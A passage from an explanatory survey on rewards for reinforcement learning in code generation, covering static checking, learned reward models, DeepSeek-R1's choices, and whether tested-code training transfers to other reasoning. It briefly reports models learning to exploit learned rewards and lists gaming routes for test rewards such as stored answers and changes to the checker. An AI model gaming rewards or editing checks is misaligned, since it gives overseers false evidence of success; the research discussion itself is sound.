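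Some rewards need neither test runs nor a learned judge. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) used static checking, which looks for defects in the text of a program. The experiments included DiffuCoder, which refines a whole program in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. DiffuCoder scored 67.1 on HumanEval with static checking and 53.9 with a reward from tests. The gains on MBPP and LiveCodeBench were less than one point. Each rollout took 26.5 seconds with static checking, compared with 29.3 with tests. Static checking may help a weak model that rarely passes tests, but it does not check whether a program solves the problem, so it would find no defect in Program D, which only prints 0.

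A learned model can also evaluate the tests themselves. *RM-RF* (Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict whether a new unit test will run properly, reach more of the code and catch more errors deliberately added to the code. Its F1 score averaged 0.69 across the three predictions, so it can help sort candidate tests but makes too many mistakes to replace running them.

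### Why DeepSeek-R1 used no reward model for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a widely used reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, gives the best-known case against learned rewards. For mathematics, programming and logic, the company rewarded only correct results and the required format. Programs for contest problems had to pass a set of tests. According to the report, DeepSeek did not use an outcome reward model or a process reward model because models learned to exploit such rewards during long training, and because retraining the reward model would take more computing power and complicate the process.

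*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives two further reasons against PRMs, which the team tried early in the project and gave up. It was hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct.

Steps are easier to define in programming, where lines and functions provide natural boundaries. They are still hard to judge because a later line can make up for an earlier mistake, as with the missing "+ 1". The DeepSeek team's claim that a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" is too strong. Dai and colleagues limited the size of the step reward, and their models improved. *DeepSeekMath*, from the same company, had also reported better results with a PRM. DeepSeek's experience is still valuable evidence about very long training, but the team gives practical reasons without a measured comparison.

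The company used reward models where it had no reliable automatic check. It trained one on 66,000 pairs of answers to score helpfulness and another on 106,000 labeled examples to score safety. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, it applied these preference rewards only during the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use led to reward hacking.

### What tests leave out

A test compares outputs, so it cannot check the reasoning that produced a program. A model could justify program B with the false claim that removing a letter always breaks a palindrome, and the program would still pass a suite without "iiiiiii". Even a correct program can come with a wrong explanation, which is the programming counterpart of trace error. A reward based only on tests does not directly reduce this kind of error.

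Tests also don't measure how clear a program is. Two programs with the same outputs get the same reward, even if one has meaningful names and a simple structure and the other is almost unreadable. Security flaws can also go undetected unless someone writes a test for them. Masud and colleagues recommend adding learned judgments of such qualities only after a program has passed its tests, so that an incorrect program can't be rewarded for good style.

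Some tasks have no suitable test. Unfinished code may not run, and a written description of a program has no output to compare. For these tasks, Masud and colleagues found that researchers mostly reward similarity to a reference text or use a learned judge. Uesato and colleagues similarly recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

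People can judge reasoning and clarity, but too slowly for reinforcement learning. One training run by Li and colleagues produced more than ten times as many solutions as Lightman and colleagues' whole labeled training set contained. In practice, people label a limited set of solutions once, and a reward model learns to imitate their labels. The last two columns of the table overlap because a learned reward model can get its labels from people, tests or another model.

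| | Unit tests | Human step labels | Learned reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per label | Often a few seconds of computing, once a good suite exists | A trained person's time for every solution | One pass through the model, after the cost of labels and training |
| What is judged | The whole program on chosen inputs, or one function if it has its own tests | Each step, often only up to the first mistake | A whole program or single steps, depending on the training labels |
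| Typical errors | Gaps that let wrong programs pass, and faulty tests that reject correct ones | Missed mistakes and disagreement between labelers | Wrong scores for unfamiliar programs, and errors copied from the labels |
| Openness to gaming | Stored answers, gaps in the suite, changes to the checker | Low for a fixed set of solutions, though a convincing mistake can get through | High in long training, lower with limits on the reward and checks of the code |
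| Problems covered | Tasks with outputs that a computer can check | Tasks that people understand and can divide into steps | Any task with enough reliable labels, including tasks without an executable check |
| What it can miss | Unsound reasoning, unclear code, untested security flaws | Errors that appear only when the program runs | Anything that the training labels did not capture |

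## Whether training on tested code improves other reasoning

Most reasoning tasks have no test suite, so training on tested code would be worth much more if it also improved reasoning in general. A claim that it does can mean four different things:

1. The model solves more new problems of the kind it trained on.
2. It scores higher on other programming benchmarks.
3. It reasons better on tasks without code, such as mathematics or logic puzzles.
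4. It solves problems that it could not solve before in any number of attempts, instead of solving the same ones more reliably.

A model's improvement on the kind of problem it was trained on is weak evidence that it will improve at other programming tasks or at reasoning in general. Training on CodeSeq, for example, helped Qwen2.5-7B a great deal on new sequence problems, much less on other programming benchmarks, and hardly at all on MMLU and the ARC puzzles.

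### Training on code alone

The simplest test of the third claim is to train a model only on code and then give it other tasks. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) did this with the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Training used GRPO, a binary reward and about 12,000 problems from LeetCode and TACO. Both versions improved on HumanEval and MBPP, which supports the second claim. The table gives their percentage scores on tasks without code. AIME is a difficult mathematics contest, Countdown is the arithmetic game described earlier, and the last two rows are logic puzzles.

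| Task | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.40 | 50.80 | 69.00 | 72.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 16.67 |
| Countdown | 1.05 | 0.04 | 24.35 | 22.59 |
| Knights and knaves | 17.86 | 13.85 | 10.14 | 17.57 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.27 | 31.24 | 31.50 | 32.14 |

The Instruct model improved on four of the five tasks, but most of the gains are small. On AIME, the difference is one problem out of 30. On MATH500, it is 15 out of 500, which could be due to chance. The gain on knights and knaves is the clearest.

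After the code training, the base model got worse on four tasks. Li, Pan and colleagues found that it often formatted its answers inconsistently, so the grading program could not read them. Some of the decline may therefore not reflect worse reasoning. The base model also gained 31 points on Zebra puzzles, but it started near zero and ended level with the untrained Instruct model, so it may mainly have learned to give a complete answer in the required form. Training on mathematics also raised this score, to about 21.

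Training the base model on knights-and-knaves puzzles improved its mathematics more than training it on code did, raising its MATH500 score to 68.4.

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared more domains. Its dataset, Guru, contains 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does without running it) and questions about tables. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, so one run of each model used only code, with the binary reward.

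Training on other domains readily raised scores on easier mathematics benchmarks such as MATH500, but raised AIME scores much less. Scores on logic and simulation tasks rose little unless the model trained on problems of that kind, and the same was largely true of table tasks. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose mathematics scores improved with training in other domains, while its logic and puzzle scores depended mostly on training data from those domains.

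Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from pretraining. The models had already seen a lot of mathematics, and almost any reinforcement learning may help them use it. Earlier experiments improved Qwen models' mathematics scores even with random rewards. A higher mathematics score after training on code is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to reason from code. Better results on unfamiliar logic puzzles would be stronger evidence, but transfer was weakest on those tasks.

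### Mathematics helps code more than code helps mathematics

In *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), Chen, Yang and colleagues at Nvidia started from stronger models, the 7B and 14B versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen. They trained these models first on mathematics alone and then on 8,520 programming problems, again with the binary reward.

| Stage | AIME 2024 (7B) | AIME 2025 (7B) | LiveCodeBench v5 (7B) | AIME 2024 (14B) | AIME 2025 (14B) | LiveCodeBench v5 (14B) |
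|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.5 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 69.7 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| After mathematics | 65.9 | 52.5 | 44.4 | 76.6 | 63.4 | 58.6 |
| After code | 66.9 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 75.7 | 63.9 | 61.1 |

Mathematics training raised LiveCodeBench scores by 6.8 and 5.5 points. Code training changed AIME scores by at most one point in either direction, which is close to the sampling error. The models could still have improved on AIME, because a final stage of mathematics training added 2 to 3.5 points.

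The second stage used only code, but it started from models that had just trained on mathematics. The results show that training on code did not make these models worse at mathematics, but they cannot show how it would have affected a model that had not trained on mathematics first.

Two more papers found that training on mathematics transfers better to programming than the reverse. *ROSS* (2026) describes a method for retraining a model on selected parts of its own earlier attempts. After training on code alone, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lost 1.77 points on AIME 2025 but gained 1.61 on AIME 2026 and 2.70 on HMMT, another mathematics contest. After training on mathematics alone, it improved on every programming benchmark in the comparison. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several answers. Training on mathematics also improved their choices among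 programs, but training on programs brought only limited gains in mathematics.

That paper attributes the problem partly to unit tests, which give a noisier signal than checking a mathematical answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues found some evidence that noise matters. Programming accuracy dropped suddenly partway through training when they added problems with weak tests, and it stopped improving early when they added problems with faulty tests. But these results concern programming, so they do not show that better tests would improve performance in mathematics.

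Many other experiments train on code together with other domains. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026), for example, reports gains in code, logic and mathematics from such training, so it is unclear how much the code contributed.

### CodeI/O and the prediction of inputs and outputs

*CodeI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) changes the exercise by giving the model a finished program and asking it to explain in ordinary language what the program would do. In the palindrome example, the model might receive program A and the word "hannah" and have to predict the output, 5. In the reverse task, it would receive the output 5 and have to find a word that produces it.

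The researchers collected about 810,000 code files. DeepSeek-V2.5 turned them into executable functions and wrote an input generator for each. Running the functions on these inputs produced the correct outputs. About 455,000 files remained after filtering, and DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the reasoning for 3.5 million prediction tasks based on them. The researchers then trained four base models on this text using supervised fine-tuning, with no reward from tests, before a second stage of general instruction training.

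The table gives average scores on 14 benchmarks. The last column leaves out three in which the model must give the inputs or outputs of programs, because this closely resembles the training task.

| Base model | Instruction training only | With CodeI/O first | Gain | Gain without the three code benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.8 | 57.2 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 49.3 | 51.2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
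| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 51.6 | 53.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.5 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The gains outside code are modest, but they appear in all four models. Training on 7.7 million samples of ordinary code changed the averages by half a point or less. The researchers also trained Qwen to write the function from its description, as in a normal programming exercise. It scored 54.9, almost the same as with no first stage, though this version of the data contained far fewer examples. The benefit therefore seems to come from following a program's logic in words on many different inputs.

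Checking the answers made little difference. About half of DeepSeek-V2.5's first predictions were wrong. Removing those lowered Qwen's average from 57.2 to 56.5, and removing a random half of the data instead lowered it to 56.7. A second version, CodeI/O++, kept the wrong answers but added the result of running the code, followed by a second attempt. Compared with the first version, this raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points for three models and lowered it by 0.1 for the fourth.

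Later work added rewards to this kind of exercise. According to *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ExecVerify also trains the model to predict which statement runs next and what value a variable has. A computer can check each answer against the record of the run, so the model gets feedback on individual steps. But ExecVerify scores the questions separately, so a model can earn credit for answers that contradict each other.

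### LogicPro and the staircase puzzle

An older dataset removes the code from the question altogether. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *LogicPro*, turned 2,360 LeetCode problems into 540,000 puzzles in words. One of them comes from a problem about the number of ways to climb n stairs when each move covers one or two steps:

1. GPT-4 writes test inputs for the problem, up to 300 in total. One of them is n = 22.
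2. A language model combines the problem with this input and adds a story, in which someone has to climb 22 stairs as a fitness challenge.
3. The model adapts the standard Python solution to this case and adds commands that print the important intermediate values.
4. The computer runs the program. Each number is the sum of the two before it, so the values are 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, up to the answer, 28,657.
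5. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct receives the puzzle and these values and writes a solution in words. It explains that the last move must start from either one or two stairs below the top, which is why the two previous numbers are added.

The smaller model then trains on the puzzle and the written solution. Other checks remove puzzles that do not match their program, cannot be solved, or cause an error when the program runs.

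The program makes the final answer and the intermediate values reliable, but nothing checks the sentences around them. Another puzzle in the paper is whether 9, 5, 8 and 2 can make 24. In the written solution, 9 + 5 + 8 = 22 is rejected as "too high", although adding the remaining 2 gives 24. The correct answer appears later in the solution, so the false step stays in the training data.

Jiang and colleagues trained two models on different versions of the data. The table shows the models' weighted average scores over ten benchmarks of logic, reading and mathematics.

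| Training data | Qwen2-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeetCode problems and programs | 42.2 | 38.5 |
| Worded puzzles, solutions written without intermediate values | 49.0 | 45.1 |
| Worded puzzles, solutions written with intermediate values | 51.2 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain came from the puzzles and the larger model's written solutions. Adding values from the running program contributed 2.2 points for Qwen2-7B and 1.1 for Llama3-8B. The first comparison is uneven because the original set has only 2,360 examples. The comparison with and without program values uses the same puzzles and the same teacher, so it is fairly direct evidence that information from running a program can improve training for reasoning in words.

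### New abilities or more reliable ones

The fourth claim is the most disputed. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable without giving them new abilities. They compared trained models with their starting models by pass@k, with k running into the hundreds. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the starting models overtook them as k grew.

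For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@128 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, code and questions about images. They also found that the starting models could already produce the kinds of solutions the trained models gave, but that training a model to imitate a stronger one could add new kinds.

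Code has an advantage over mathematics in this dispute because a wrong program is unlikely to pass a whole test suite by luck, while a wrong derivation can still end in the right number. This advantage depends on good tests, especially when k, the number of programs written per problem, is large. If each wrong program has an independent one in 1,000 chance of passing, a model that writes 1,024 wrong programs has a 64% chance that at least one passes.

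Chen, Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about code. On LiveCodeBench v6, their trained 7B model stayed about 10 points ahead of its starting model at every k from 1 to 1,024. It also solved 23 problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. The second result is weaker evidence of new abilities, because a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts more than half the time.

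The two teams may disagree because they studied different training runs. The Nvidia models were trained for a long time in several stages, including on mathematics. Their starting point is a less likely explanation, because DeepCoder-14B, a programming model in the other study, also started from a distilled DeepSeek model.

The results also depend on the task and on how the models are sampled. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5 on all six domains of Guru. On AIME, the 7B starting model caught up with its trained version at k = 64, but the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its starting model. On Zebra puzzles, which were probably rare in pretraining, both trained models solved a wider range of problems than their starting models. More random sampling also improved the trained models' pass@k at large k, so part of the apparent loss of ability may be a loss of variety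 in their answers.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the models' average pass@256 in mathematics by 0.5 points. The researchers then added a few teacher solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve, followed by more reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 to 9.8 points above that of the starting models. New abilities therefore seem possible, but here the models needed outside help to find the first solutions.

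Case-level feedback might provide such help without a teacher. The best example is the HAS experiment by Sun and colleagues, in which a warm-up with the pass-rate reward led to almost complete success on problems the model had never solved in 128 attempts. On ordinary contest problems, however, the pass-rate reward led to a lower pass@16 than the binary reward.

### What a convincing test would need

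The experiments on transfer mostly compare code with other subjects, so they cannot show whether separate results for each test case improve reasoning. A convincing experiment would train copies of one model on the same programming problems, some with case-level feedback and some with the binary reward, and then test them all on tasks without code. Each copy would get the same amount of computing, including any used by helper models.

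A test of transfer should include tasks that rarely improve after unrelated training, such as Zebra puzzles. A run with random rewards would show how much of any gain in mathematics comes from reinforcement learning itself. Several runs with each reward would be needed to detect differences of one or two points, and pass@k at large k would show whether training had expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

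None of the studies above meets these conditions. Li, Liu and colleagues compared the pass-rate and binary rewards on the same problems with the same number of updates, but measured only programming. Li, Pan and colleagues, and Cheng and colleagues, tested other reasoning after training on code alone, but used only the binary reward in those runs. *GlyphBench* (2026) also tests a code-trained model on reasoning problems outside programming, but does so to compare training on code and mathematics with training on games.

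The closest experiment is in mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, with either a dense or a sparse reward from an automatic checker. It then tested four runs with each reward on four general mathematics benchmarks. Scores on the training task were about the same under both rewards, and the improvement on the general benchmarks came from reinforcement learning rather than from the earlier imitation stage. Repeating this experiment with programs and unit tests, and including logic puzzles in the final evaluation, would answer most of the question.
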